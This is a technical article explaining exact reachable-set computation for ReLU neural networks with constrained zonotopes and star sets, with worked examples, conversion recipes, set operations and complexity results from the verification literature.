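# Constrained and Hybrid Zonotopes for Exact Reachability of ReLU Neural Networks

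## What is the exact reachable set of a ReLU network?

The reachable set of a neural network is the set of all outputs it can produce from a given set of inputs. A computation of this set is exact when it includes every such output and no others. Researchers in control engineering and neural network verification compute reachable sets using constrained zonotopes and hybrid zonotopes, two formats for storing a set of points in a computer. A constrained zonotope describes one convex shape with flat sides. A hybrid zonotope has extra variables that can take only two values, which lets it describe many such shapes at once.

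Much of the interest in reachable sets comes from networks that steer machines. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in sensor data about the aircraft and a nearby intruder and advises the aircraft to hold course or turn. Sensor readings vary continuously, so engineers cannot test them all. A guarantee that the network never reports a clear path when an intruder is close and on a collision course has to hold for every such reading. Katz and colleagues proved properties of this kind.

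### ReLU networks and activation patterns

A feed-forward neural network transforms a list of numbers in stages, or layers. Every neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's results, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a simple function to the total. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, max(v, 0), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Write x for the network's input, W for the weights, w for the biases, v for the inputs of the neurons, h for their outputs and y for the output of the network. A network with L layers of ReLU neurons then computes

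$$h^0 = x, \qquad v^\ell = W^\ell h^{\ell-1} + w^\ell, \qquad h^\ell = \max(v^\ell, 0) \quad (\ell = 1, \dots, L), \qquad y = W^{L+1} h^L + w^{L+1},$$

where the maximum applies to each entry separately. The last step has no ReLU.

A neuron is on when its input v is at least 0, so that h = v, and off when v is at most 0, so that h = 0. The activation pattern is the list saying which neurons are on and which are off. With N neurons there are 2^N conceivable lists. At v = 0 a neuron counts as both on and off, which is harmless because both rules give h = 0. (Some authors choose differently. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, treat a neuron with input 0 as off, so that each input has exactly one pattern. The looser convention has the advantage that every region of inputs includes its own boundary.)

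### Why the reachable set is a finite union of polytopes

A set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points, and the convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. A polytope, such as a segment, triangle or cube, is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Equivalently, it is the convex hull of finitely many points. Adding a linear inequality to a polytope gives another polytope, possibly smaller or empty. An affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) also turns a polytope into a polytope, because it sends the convex hull of a set of points to the convex hull of their images.

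Now take a polytope X of inputs and fix one activation pattern s. The inputs of the first layer's neurons are affine functions of x whatever the pattern. Once the pattern says which of those neurons are on, their outputs are affine in x too, since each is either v or 0. The second layer's inputs are then affine in x, and the argument repeats to the end of the network. Two things follow for the inputs that share the pattern s:

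- The conditions "v is at least 0" for neurons that are on and "v is at most 0" for neurons that are off are linear inequalities in x. The inputs in X that satisfy them therefore form a polytope, P_s.
- On P_s the whole network is a single affine map, y = A_s x + c_s. The outputs it produces there form a polytope as well.

Every input has at least one pattern, so the polytopes P_s cover X between them, and the reachable set is

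$$Y = \bigcup_{s} \{A_s x + c_s : x \in P_s\},$$

a union of at most 2^N polytopes. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, states the result as a theorem about the graph of the network, the set of pairs (input, output). Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, had already turned the idea into an algorithm, which pushes a union of polyhedra through one layer at a time.

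Many of the 2^N patterns never occur. Stargalla and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, x and y, and six neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Only seven of its 64 patterns occur, and because different patterns can share a formula, the function has just three affine formulas, 0, −x and −y.

### The running example

A small example has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, whose inputs are x and −x. The network outputs both neurons' values, (max(x, 0), max(−x, 0)). The four patterns give the following results.

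| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs with this pattern | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x from 0 to 1 | (x, 0): the segment from the origin to (1, 0) |
| off | on | x from −1 to 0 | (0, −x): the segment from the origin to (0, 1) |
| on | on | x = 0 only | the origin |
| off | off | x = 0 only | the origin |

The reachable set is an L made of two segments that meet at the origin. Two of the four patterns contribute only one point, which the others already cover. Katz and colleagues illustrate with nearly the same network, which has one input, two ReLU neurons and a single output that always equals the input. Subtracting the second output of the example from the first also gives x.

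The L is not convex. It contains its end points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not their midpoint, (½, ½), which is unreachable because x and −x are never both positive. Any convex set that contains the L must also contain the whole triangle with corners at the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1). This triangle is the convex hull of the L, the smallest convex set that contains it, and it has area ½ even though the L has zero area.

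### Exact sets and over-approximations

A safety property specifies an unsafe region of outputs, and a network is safe if its reachable set does not intersect that region. The exact reachable set can therefore either prove or refute safety. A common shortcut is to compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set and usually some unreachable points. If the over-approximation does not intersect the unsafe region, the network is safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of unreachable points. An under-approximation lies inside the reachable set, so any overlap with the unsafe region refutes safety. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (Kopetzki and Günnemann, 2020) computes under-approximations.

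The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines the standard terms. A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and reports a violation only when there is one. Over-approximation gives soundness without completeness.

Suppose an output in the running example is unsafe when both coordinates are at least ¼. The L does not intersect this region, so the network is safe. The triangle does intersect it, for instance at (½, ½), so a verifier that uses only the triangle has to return "unknown".

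The triangle is enough when the unsafe region is a single linear inequality, because a linear expression such as y₁ + y₂ has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull. This may no longer hold once the triangle is passed through another layer. Suppose a second layer computes min(h₁, h₂), which ReLU neurons can do as h₁ − max(h₁ − h₂, 0). The true output is 0 for every input, but the output computed from the triangle can be as large as ½. Checking whether the output can reach ¼ therefore gives a false alarm, even though the check is a single linear inequality. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, describe this accumulation of error as the main weakness of training methods that rely on convex over-approximation, since the result may be too loose to be useful for large input sets or complex networks.

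Over-approximation remains popular because it takes less computation. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) uses the verification tool NNV, which has an exact and an approximate method. The exact method is sound and complete but often infeasible for very large networks. The approximate method is faster and sound, but not complete.

"Exact" also assumes real-number arithmetic, but computers round. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that rounds each operation pessimistically, so that the computed range always contains the true value. Without a precaution like this, an implementation is exact only up to rounding error.

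### Why compute the whole set

A yes-or-no verifier can show that a network is unsafe with a single bad input, but that gives little information to someone who has to fix the network. Yang and colleagues compute the exact unsafe part of the reachable set, trace it back to all the inputs that produce it, add examples from those input regions to the training data, and repeat until the network is provably safe and still performs well. They repaired every network they tried on two benchmarks, an aircraft collision-avoidance controller and a rocket lander, with negligible loss of performance.

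Violations can also be widespread. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) trains a ReLU network to serve as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path of a system and so proves that the system settles down. In its introductory example, an early candidate with eight neurons divides a square of states into 16 regions, and the network is affine on each. Ten of the regions contain violations, and the verifier adds counterexamples from all ten to the next round of training.

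This use does not always need exactness. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that training only requires covering the violating inputs, because a direct check of each sampled input removes the harmless ones. An over-approximation therefore only wastes some samples. But *PREMAP* (2024) notes that an over-approximation of the acceptable inputs cannot soundly answer a quantitative question, such as whether at least 95 percent of the inputs lead to an acceptable output, because it may include unacceptable ones.

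Tracing outputs back to inputs requires the network's graph, the set of input-output pairs, because the output set Y doesn't record which input produced each output. In the running example, the graph consists of the points (x, max(x, 0), max(−x, 0)), which form two segments in three dimensions that meet at the origin. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) emphasize in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* that once they have the graph over a large box of inputs, they can change the input set inside that box without redoing the work on the network.

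### Linear programs, integer programs and the cost of exactness

Almost every question about these sets reduces to one of two standard computing problems. One is the linear program (LP), the problem of finding real numbers that maximize or minimize a linear expression while satisfying linear equations and inequalities. Computers can solve LPs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length.

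A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must be integers. For ReLU networks, each of these variables takes one of two values. Deciding whether a MILP has any solution is NP-complete.

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer when given a suitable short certificate. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

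Testing whether one polytope overlaps an unsafe polytope is an LP. Testing a whole ReLU network is a MILP, because each neuron brings an on/off choice. If v is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge v, \qquad h \le u\,\delta, \qquad h \le v - l(1 - \delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}$$

hold for some δ exactly when h = max(v, 0), as Gokavarapu proves. Setting δ = 1 forces h = v, and δ = 0 forces h = 0.

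There is almost certainly no general way to avoid the on/off choices, because it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input leads to an output satisfying given linear inequalities. Katz and colleagues first proved this by translating 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's three terms, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. The network adds up these expressions, and the question becomes whether the sum can reach the number of clauses.

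The result holds, but its proof had two gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. First, the proof must force each input to be 0 or 1, but the original construction also allowed other values, such as 2ε, where ε is the small tolerance in the construction. Sälzer and Lange replace it with max(½ − x, 0) + max(x − ½, 0) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Second, Katz and colleagues proposed the bad input itself as the certificate, without showing that a short one exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on or off state of each neuron, which leaves only an LP to solve.

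Their version also shows that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded by a constant, but NP-hard if that number can grow, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

The number of affine regions also depends on the number of inputs. For d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons, it is at most of order n^(Ld), according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025). With two inputs and one layer of 50 neurons, there are over 10^15 conceivable activation patterns, but 50 straight lines cut a plane into at most 1,276 regions. Listing the regions is practical here but becomes impractical as d grows. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (that 3-SAT takes exponential time), Froese and colleagues also show that for a fixed number of layers the running time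 must grow roughly like n to a power proportional to d, so simple enumeration is close to the best possible in the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues prove that even for one hidden layer, counting the regions is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

Worst cases are a poor guide to particular networks, though. In 2020, Kopetzki and Günnemann considered exact computation infeasible even for tiny networks. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a parallel algorithm that can find every polytope for networks with thousands of neurons, but notes that most modern networks are at least ten times larger.

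Unless P = NP, the hardness result rules out an exact method that is fast on every network. A method can list the polytopes one by one, but the list may become exponentially long. It can instead represent the on/off choices as binary variables, which keeps the description short but postpones the search until someone queries the set.

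## Why are constrained zonotopes and star sets equivalent?

Each piece of an exact reachable set is a polytope, so a program that computes the set needs a way to store polytopes. One way is the half-space form, which lists the inequalities that bound the polytope. Each inequality defines a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. This form suits neural networks badly because every layer applies an affine map, and when a map reduces a polytope to fewer dimensions, the number of inequalities can grow exponentially.

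Constrained zonotopes and star sets both avoid this problem by constraining a separate list of variables and storing an affine map from those variables to the points of the set. Control engineers developed the constrained zonotope, while the verification tool NNV uses stars. Every constrained zonotope is a star set, every bounded star set is a constrained zonotope, and a short procedure converts each into the other.

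### Zonotopes and constrained zonotopes

A zonotope is a set of the form

$$Z = \{c + G\xi : -1 \le \xi_j \le 1 \text{ for every } j\}.$$

The vector c is the centre, the columns of the matrix G are the generators, and the numbers ξ_j are the factors. With centre (½, ½) and generators (½, 0) and (0, ½), the zonotope is the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Extra generators can give a zonotope more sides, but it is always symmetric about its centre, because flipping the sign of every factor turns c + Gξ into c − Gξ, which is also in the set. A triangle has no such symmetry, so it is never a zonotope.

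The symmetry was a nuisance for Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained zonotopes*, who worked on state estimation and fault detection. A state estimator tracks every state a machine could be in, given noisy sensors. Each new measurement cuts part of that set away, and what remains is usually lopsided. Scott and colleagues therefore added linear equations on the factors:

$$Z = \{c + G\xi : -1 \le \xi_j \le 1,\; A\xi = b\}, \qquad \text{written } \langle G, c, A, b\rangle.$$

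The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the convex hull of the L in the running example, now has a description:

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} ½ & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & ½ & 0\end{bmatrix}, \quad c = \begin{bmatrix} ½ \\ ½ \end{bmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1\end{bmatrix}, \quad b = -1.$$

The first two factors generate the square. The third has a zero generator, so it doesn't move the point directly, but the equation ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = −1 makes y₁ + y₂ equal to (1 − ξ₃)/2, which is at most 1 because ξ₃ ≥ −1.

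### How equations break the symmetry

A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map. A constrained zonotope is the image of a slice through the cube, as described with the software toolbox *zonoLAB* (2023). In the example, the cube has three dimensions, and the plane ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = −1 cuts it in a triangle with corners (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). The plane misses the center of the cube, so the slice need not be symmetric. If b were 0, flipping all the signs of a point in the slice would give another point in the slice, and the set would be symmetric.

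Scott and colleagues illustrate their definition with the same slice, using centre 0 and generators (1.5, 1), (−1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −1), which gives a triangle with corners (2.5, 1.5), (−3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −2.5). *Hybrid zonotopes* (Bird, Pangborn and colleagues, 2021) reuses the example with b = 1 instead of −1, which rotates the triangle by 180 degrees.

Scott and colleagues prove that a set is a constrained zonotope if and only if it is a convex polytope. Every constrained zonotope is a polytope because slicing a cube gives a polytope and an affine map keeps it one. The converse uses slacks, where a slack is the amount by which a point satisfies one of the polytope's inequalities. Each slack stays within a fixed range because the polytope is bounded, and the slacks satisfy linear equations because each is an affine function of the point. For the triangle, the slacks are y₁, y₂ and 1 −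 y₁ − y₂, which all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Stretching each range to [−1, 1] gives the three factors above, and the condition that the slacks add up to 1 becomes ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = −1.

### Star sets

A star set also has a centre and a list of vectors, but general inequalities restrict its coefficients:

$$S = \{c + V\alpha : C\alpha \le d\}.$$

The columns of V are the basis vectors, and the condition Cα ≤ d is the predicate. The triangle is a star with centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the predicate α₁ ≥ 0, α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, which has two variables and three inequalities.

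*Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) lists star sets among the non-convex sets because the general definition allows any predicate. Work on ReLU networks uses linear predicates, which make the star sets convex.

A star set with a linear predicate is the same as an AH-polytope, which is the image of a polytope in half-space form under an affine map. The predicate defines the polytope, and the map is α ↦ c + Vα. The slides *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* list linear star sets and AH-polytopes as one representation. Raghuraman and Koeln (2020) prove in *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* that a non-empty set is a constrained zonotope if and only if it is an AH-polytope, so constrained zonotopes and linear star sets are equivalent. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification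 of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, use the fact that every constrained zonotope is a star to run an existing star algorithm for ReLU networks on constrained zonotopes.

### From constrained zonotope to star

Keep the centre, use the generators as basis vectors and let the factors be the predicate variables. The bounds −1 ≤ ξ_j ≤ 1 are already inequalities, and each equation becomes two of them:

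$$\xi \le 1, \quad -\xi \le 1, \quad A\xi \le b, \quad -A\xi \le -b.$$

A constrained zonotope with n_g generators and n_c constraints becomes a star with n_g variables and 2n_g + 2n_c inequalities. For the triangle, this gives three variables and eight inequalities, whereas the star above has two variables and three inequalities.

Raghuraman and Koeln get a smaller star by solving the equations first. Assume that A has no redundant rows (Gaussian elimination removes them), pick one solution s of Aξ = b, and let the columns of T be a basis for the solutions of Aξ = 0. Every solution then has the form ξ = s + Tζ with ζ unrestricted, so

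$$Z = \{(c + Gs) + GT\zeta : -1 \le s + T\zeta \le 1\}.$$

This star has n_g − n_c variables and 2n_g inequalities. For the triangle, substituting ξ₃ = −1 − ξ₁ − ξ₂ leaves two variables and six inequalities. Three of these (ξ₁ ≤ 1, ξ₂ ≤ 1 and ξ₁ + ξ₂ ≥ −2) follow from the other three, which define the sides of the triangle.

### From star to constrained zonotope

Take a non-empty star with m variables and p inequalities. The recipe is the one in Scott and colleagues' proof, applied to the predicate:

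1. Find a lower bound l_j and an upper bound u_j for each α_j. If the predicate does not state them, 2m LPs find them.
2. Rescale each variable with α_j = (u_j + l_j)/2 + ξ_j(u_j − l_j)/2, so that ξ_j runs from −1 to 1.
3. For each inequality C_iα ≤ d_i, find a number σ_i that C_iα never falls below. Interval arithmetic on the bounds from the first step is enough. Then replace the inequality by the equation C_iα = (d_i + σ_i)/2 − ξ_{m+i}(d_i − σ_i)/2. As the new slack factor ξ_{m+i} runs from −1 to 1, the right-hand side covers exactly the range from σ_i to d_i.

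Write D for the diagonal matrix of half-widths (u_j − l_j)/2 and α̂ for the vector of midpoints (u_j + l_j)/2. The result is

$$\left\langle \begin{bmatrix} VD & 0\end{bmatrix},\; c + V\hat\alpha,\; \begin{bmatrix} CD & \mathrm{diag}\left(\tfrac{d-\sigma}{2}\right)\end{bmatrix},\; \tfrac{d+\sigma}{2} - C\hat\alpha \right\rangle,$$

with m + p generators and p constraints. An inequality that only bounds a single variable needs no slack factor, since step 2 has already built it in.

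For the triangle, both variables run from 0 to 1, so α₁ = ½ + ½ξ₁ and α₂ = ½ + ½ξ₂. These ranges already enforce α₁ ≥ 0 and α₂ ≥ 0, which leaves only α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. Since the sum is never below 0, the third step gives α₁ + α₂ = ½ − ½ξ₃. Substituting the rescaled variables yields ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = −1, the constrained zonotope from before, with three generators and one constraint. Giving all three inequalities a slack factor would have described the same set with five generators and three constraints.

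Conversion takes little computation, but repeated conversion makes the representation larger. Converting a star with m variables and p inequalities to a constrained zonotope and back gives a star with m + p variables and 2m + 4p inequalities, unless the program solves the equations along the way.

### The predicate has to be bounded

The first step of the recipe fails if some α_j is unbounded. For example, the star with centre 0, basis vector 1 and predicate α ≥ 0 is the half-line from 0 to infinity. No constrained zonotope can represent it, because factors between −1 and 1 can't move coordinate i further from its centre than the sum of the absolute values in row i of G.

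A star set can be bounded even if its predicate is unbounded, because the map may send every unbounded direction of the variables to zero. In that case, restricting the variables to a large enough box leaves the set unchanged, and the recipe works again.

The restriction to bounded sets rarely matters for ReLU networks, since inputs such as sensor readings and pixel values have limits. Where it does matter, both representations have extensions. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) adapts the star algorithms to unbounded input sets. The software library *ZETA* (Rego, Scott and colleagues, 2025) implements line zonotopes, which add factors with no limits. A line zonotope can be a whole line or an infinite strip, but not a half-line, because if it extends forever in one direction, it also extends forever in the opposite direction.

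### Operations in closed form

Exact computation needs a handful of operations on sets, and for constrained zonotopes each of them only rearranges matrices. The affine map z ↦ Rz + s changes the generators and the centre and leaves the constraints alone:

$$RZ + s = \langle RG,\; Rc + s,\; A,\; b\rangle.$$

The Minkowski sum of Z and W contains every sum of a point of Z and a point of W. The Cartesian product contains every pair. Both need the factors of both sets, with the two lots of constraints side by side:

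$$Z \oplus W = \left\langle \begin{bmatrix} G_z & G_w\end{bmatrix}, c_z + c_w, \begin{bmatrix} A_z & 0 \\ 0 & A_w\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} b_z \\ b_w\end{bmatrix}\right\rangle,$$

$$Z \times W = \left\langle \begin{bmatrix} G_z & 0 \\ 0 & G_w\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} c_z \\ c_w\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} A_z & 0 \\ 0 & A_w\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} b_z \\ b_w\end{bmatrix}\right\rangle.$$

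The Minkowski sum treats the two points as independent. If x lies between −1 and 1, x − x is always 0, but the Minkowski sum of [−1, 1] and its negative is [−2, 2]. Zhang and Xu warn about this for a system whose next state depends on its current state and on the output of a network that reads the same state.

The generalized intersection keeps the points z of Z for which Rz lies in Y. In state estimation, Z holds the possible states, R describes the sensors and Y is the measurement with its error. A point c_z + G_zξ qualifies if some factors γ of Y satisfy R(c_z + G_zξ) = c_y + G_yγ. Moving the factors to one side gives the last of three groups of equations:

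$$Z \cap_R Y = \{c_z + G_z\xi : \; A_z\xi = b_z, \quad A_y\gamma = b_y, \quad RG_z\xi - G_y\gamma = c_y - Rc_z\},$$

where every entry of ξ and γ lies between −1 and 1. This is a constrained zonotope whose factors are ξ and γ together. The factors in γ have zero generators, so they move nothing and only take part in the equations.

Scott and colleagues prove the formulas for the linear map, the sum and the intersection. All four appear together in *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025).

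Finally, a ReLU layer has to cut a set with a half-space {x : hᵀx ≤ f}. Raghuraman and Koeln do it with one slack factor:

$$Z \cap H = \left\langle \begin{bmatrix} G & 0\end{bmatrix}, c, \begin{bmatrix} A & 0 \\ h^TG & d_m/2\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} b \\ f - h^Tc - d_m/2\end{bmatrix}\right\rangle, \quad d_m = f - h^Tc + \sum_i |h^Tg_i|.$$

Here g_i is the i-th generator, and f − d_m is the smallest value of hᵀx over the parent zonotope, the set left when the equations are dropped. The new row constrains hᵀx to lie between that value and f. In their example the generators are (1, 0) and (1, 2), the centre is 0 and the half-space is 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. The products hᵀg_i are 3 and 5, so d_m = 3 + 8 = 11 and the new equation is 3ξ₁ + 5ξ₂ + 5.5ξ₃ = −2.5. This equation cuts off the corner (2, 2) of the parallelogram.

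The formula is wrong if d_m is negative, which happens when the parent zonotope lies entirely outside the half-space. For the segment [−1, 1] and the half-space x ≤ −2, d_m is −1 and the equation ξ₁ − ½ξ₂ = −1.5 has the solution ξ₁ = −1, ξ₂ = 1. The formula returns the point −1, although the intersection is empty. An implementation has to check the sign of d_m before using the formula.

If the second set has n_g′ generators and n_c′ constraints, and Y lies in k dimensions, the operations add the following to the size of Z.

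| Operation | Extra generators | Extra constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map | 0 | 0 |
| Minkowski sum, Cartesian product | n_g′ | n_c′ |
| Generalized intersection | n_g′ | n_c′ + k |
| Half-space intersection | 1 | 1 |

In the construction above, the equations of a constrained zonotope are little more than the old inequalities with slack variables. Scott and colleagues grant that this invites "healthy skepticism", but they answer that the constraints apply to ξ and not to z, so maps and sums leave them unchanged. Stars share this advantage for the same reason. The work of converting back to half-space form, however, grows like n_g times the number of ways to choose n + n_c − 1 items from n_g, where n is the dimension of the set. For 20 generators and 5 constraints in the plane, that is about 775,000.

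### Emptiness and bounds

Contradictory equations make a constrained zonotope empty, and the matrices don't show this at a glance. Scott and colleagues test for it with one LP:

$$Z \ne \emptyset \iff \min\{\max_j |\xi_j| : A\xi = b\} \le 1.$$

For the triangle, the minimum is ⅓, reached at ξ₁ = ξ₂ = ξ₃ = −⅓, so the set is not empty. With b = −4, the minimum would be 4/3 and the set would be empty. The same minimization tests whether a point z belongs to the set if we add the equations Gξ = z − c to Aξ = b.

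Finding the range of a linear expression hᵀx over a constrained zonotope takes two LPs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. For a plain zonotope, no LP is needed because the range is hᵀc plus or minus the sum of |hᵀg_i|. The same formula gives valid bounds for a constrained zonotope, but they can be loose. On the triangle, for example, it bounds y₁ + y₂ between 0 and 2, while the LPs give 0 and 1.

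An interval method, also from Scott and colleagues, lies between the two. It solves an equation for one factor, computes the range that the other factors allow, and tightens the bounds. For example, −2ξ₁ + ξ₂ − ξ₃ = 2 means ξ₁ = −1 + (ξ₂ − ξ₃)/2, which can't exceed 0, so the bounds on ξ₁ tighten from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0]. If any factor's range is empty, the set is empty. The method can fail to detect an empty set, but Raghuraman and Koeln tested it on one constrained zonotope and 100 random hyperplanes, 61 of which intersected the set, and it classified all 100 correctly. That set was small and two-dimensional, so the test is weak evidence for sets with hundreds of constraints.

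### What differs in practice

Intersecting a star set with a half-space adds one inequality and no variable, while intersecting a constrained zonotope with one adds an equation and a factor that acts as a slack variable. LP solvers commonly add such slack variables to inequalities anyway, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

Star sets and constrained zonotopes differ more in how redundancy can be removed. A star set's predicate is a polytope in half-space form, so LPs can be used to find and delete every inequality that the others imply. This gives a standard minimal form for polytopes in half-space form, but no such procedure is known for constrained zonotopes, according to *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (2024).

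Raghuraman and Koeln give a test for removing redundancy without changing the set. They solve one equation for one factor. If the equation and the other factors' bounds already keep that factor between −1 and 1, both the factor and the equation can be removed. In their example, they intersect the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2 with the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The square lies inside the diamond, so the intersection is the square, but the intersection formula returns four generators and the equations ξ₁ + ξ₂ = ξ₃ and ξ₁ − ξ₂ = ξ₄. Neither equation passes the test on its own. Gaussian elimination combines them into ξ₁ = (ξ₃ + ξ₄)/2 and ξ₂ = (ξ₃ − ξ₄)/2, which always lie between −1 and 1, so both factors and both equations can be removed, leaving two generators. Raghuraman and Koeln repeated this with random generators for the second set, and the method recovered the short description in all 45 cases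 where that set lay inside the diamond. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so it can miss some redundancy.

Exact reachability can only use removals like this one, which leave the set unchanged. When a larger set is acceptable, Scott and colleagues eliminate a factor even if it fails the test. The equation is absorbed into the new generators, so only the bound on the eliminated factor is lost. Eliminating ξ₃ from the triangle gives back the square, which has twice the area. To remove generators without removing equations, Scott and colleagues stack G on top of A, treat the result as an ordinary zonotope in n + n_c dimensions and merge generators there. This generally leaves at least n + n_c generators. Rego and colleagues use both steps to reduce a set in the plane from 47 generators and 15 constraints to four generators and two constraints, the fewest generators the method allows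 for that many constraints.

These reductions made constrained zonotopes practical for estimation. On random two-dimensional systems, Scott and colleagues kept three constraints per step and came within 5 percent of the exact set's volume and radius. Each step took 2.3 milliseconds, compared with 148 for polytopes in half-space form. In ten dimensions a step took 47 milliseconds, while the half-space method did not get past the fourth step within 20 minutes on most systems with four or more dimensions. They did not compare against stars, so the timings are evidence for storing constraints on separate variables, but not for using equations rather than inequalities.

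## What happens when a ReLU layer splits a set into pieces?

The affine map in a ReLU layer maps a polytope to a polytope, but the ReLU step can then bend the result, as it bends the segment in the running example into an L. A single star or constrained zonotope cannot represent an L. The most direct way to stay exact is to split the set wherever a neuron switches on or off and keep a list of the pieces.

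### Cutting at one neuron

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, handle one neuron at a time. Start with the set of neuron inputs v that the affine map produces. For neuron i:

1. Find the smallest value l and the largest value u of v_i over the set.
2. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on. Leave the set alone.
3. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off. Set coordinate i to 0.
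4. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Make two copies of the set. Restrict one to v_i ≥ 0. Restrict the other to v_i ≤ 0, then set its coordinate i to 0.

The program drops any empty part and repeats these steps for neuron i + 1 on every piece. After the last neuron, the union of the pieces in the list is the exact output of the layer. NNV still offers this method under the name Exact Star, according to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*.

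Setting a coordinate to 0 is an affine map, so the condition v_i ≤ 0 on the coefficients still applies afterwards. The same steps work for constrained zonotopes, with small differences in how the set is represented.

| Step | Star set | Constrained zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| Find l and u | two LPs | two LPs |
| Restrict to one side | add one inequality | add one equation and one slack factor |
| Set coordinate i to 0 | zero entry i of c and row i of V | zero entry i of c and row i of G |

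Zhang and Xu use the steps in the right-hand column. They cut only at unstable neurons, so the half-space formula from the previous section is always valid where they use it.

### The running example, cut by cut

The affine map sends the input interval to the segment of points (α, −α), with α between −1 and 1. The first neuron's input is α, so the neuron is unstable. The part of the segment where the neuron is on contains the points (α, −α) with α from 0 to 1. On the part where it is off, the ReLU sets the first coordinate to zero, which gives the points (0, −α) with α from −1 to 0.

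The second neuron's input is −α. On the first part, it runs from −1 to 0, so the neuron is off and the part becomes (α, 0). On the second part, it runs from 0 to 1, so the neuron is on and leaves the part unchanged. Only two of the four possible on/off patterns occur, and the two resulting pieces form the L. As a constrained zonotope, the horizontal piece has generators (1, 0) and (0, 0) and the equation −ξ₁ + ½ξ₂ = −½, which restricts ξ₁ to values from 0 to 1.

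This works as neatly only if the program computes the second neuron's range after the first cut. Tran and colleagues compute all the ranges once, at the start of the layer, when both neurons still range from −1 to 1, so the program also cuts at the second neuron. If both halves of every cut include the boundary, the list grows to four pieces, two of which contain only the origin. The emptiness test can't reliably remove them, because its LP has a minimum of exactly 1, which is the threshold, so the result depends on rounding. The final result is still correct, but every later layer has to process the extra pieces.

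Larger pieces can be redundant as well. Tran and colleagues illustrate a cut at the first neuron with the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. After both neurons, the four pieces are the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], two of its sides and one of its corners. The first piece already contains the whole reachable set. The other three still matter for tracing an output back to its inputs, since each comes from a different quarter of the original square.

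### Finding the ranges with fewer linear programs

Solving two LPs per neuron for every piece takes a lot of computation. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) avoids many of these LPs by storing an ordinary zonotope alongside each star. The zonotope undergoes the same affine maps but not the cuts, so it always contains the star, and a simple sum gives its range at each neuron. If that range has only one sign, the neuron is stable and needs no LP.

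Otherwise, the method evaluates v_i at one known point of the star. If v_i is positive there, the neuron can be on, and solving one LP for the minimum of v_i shows whether it can also be off.

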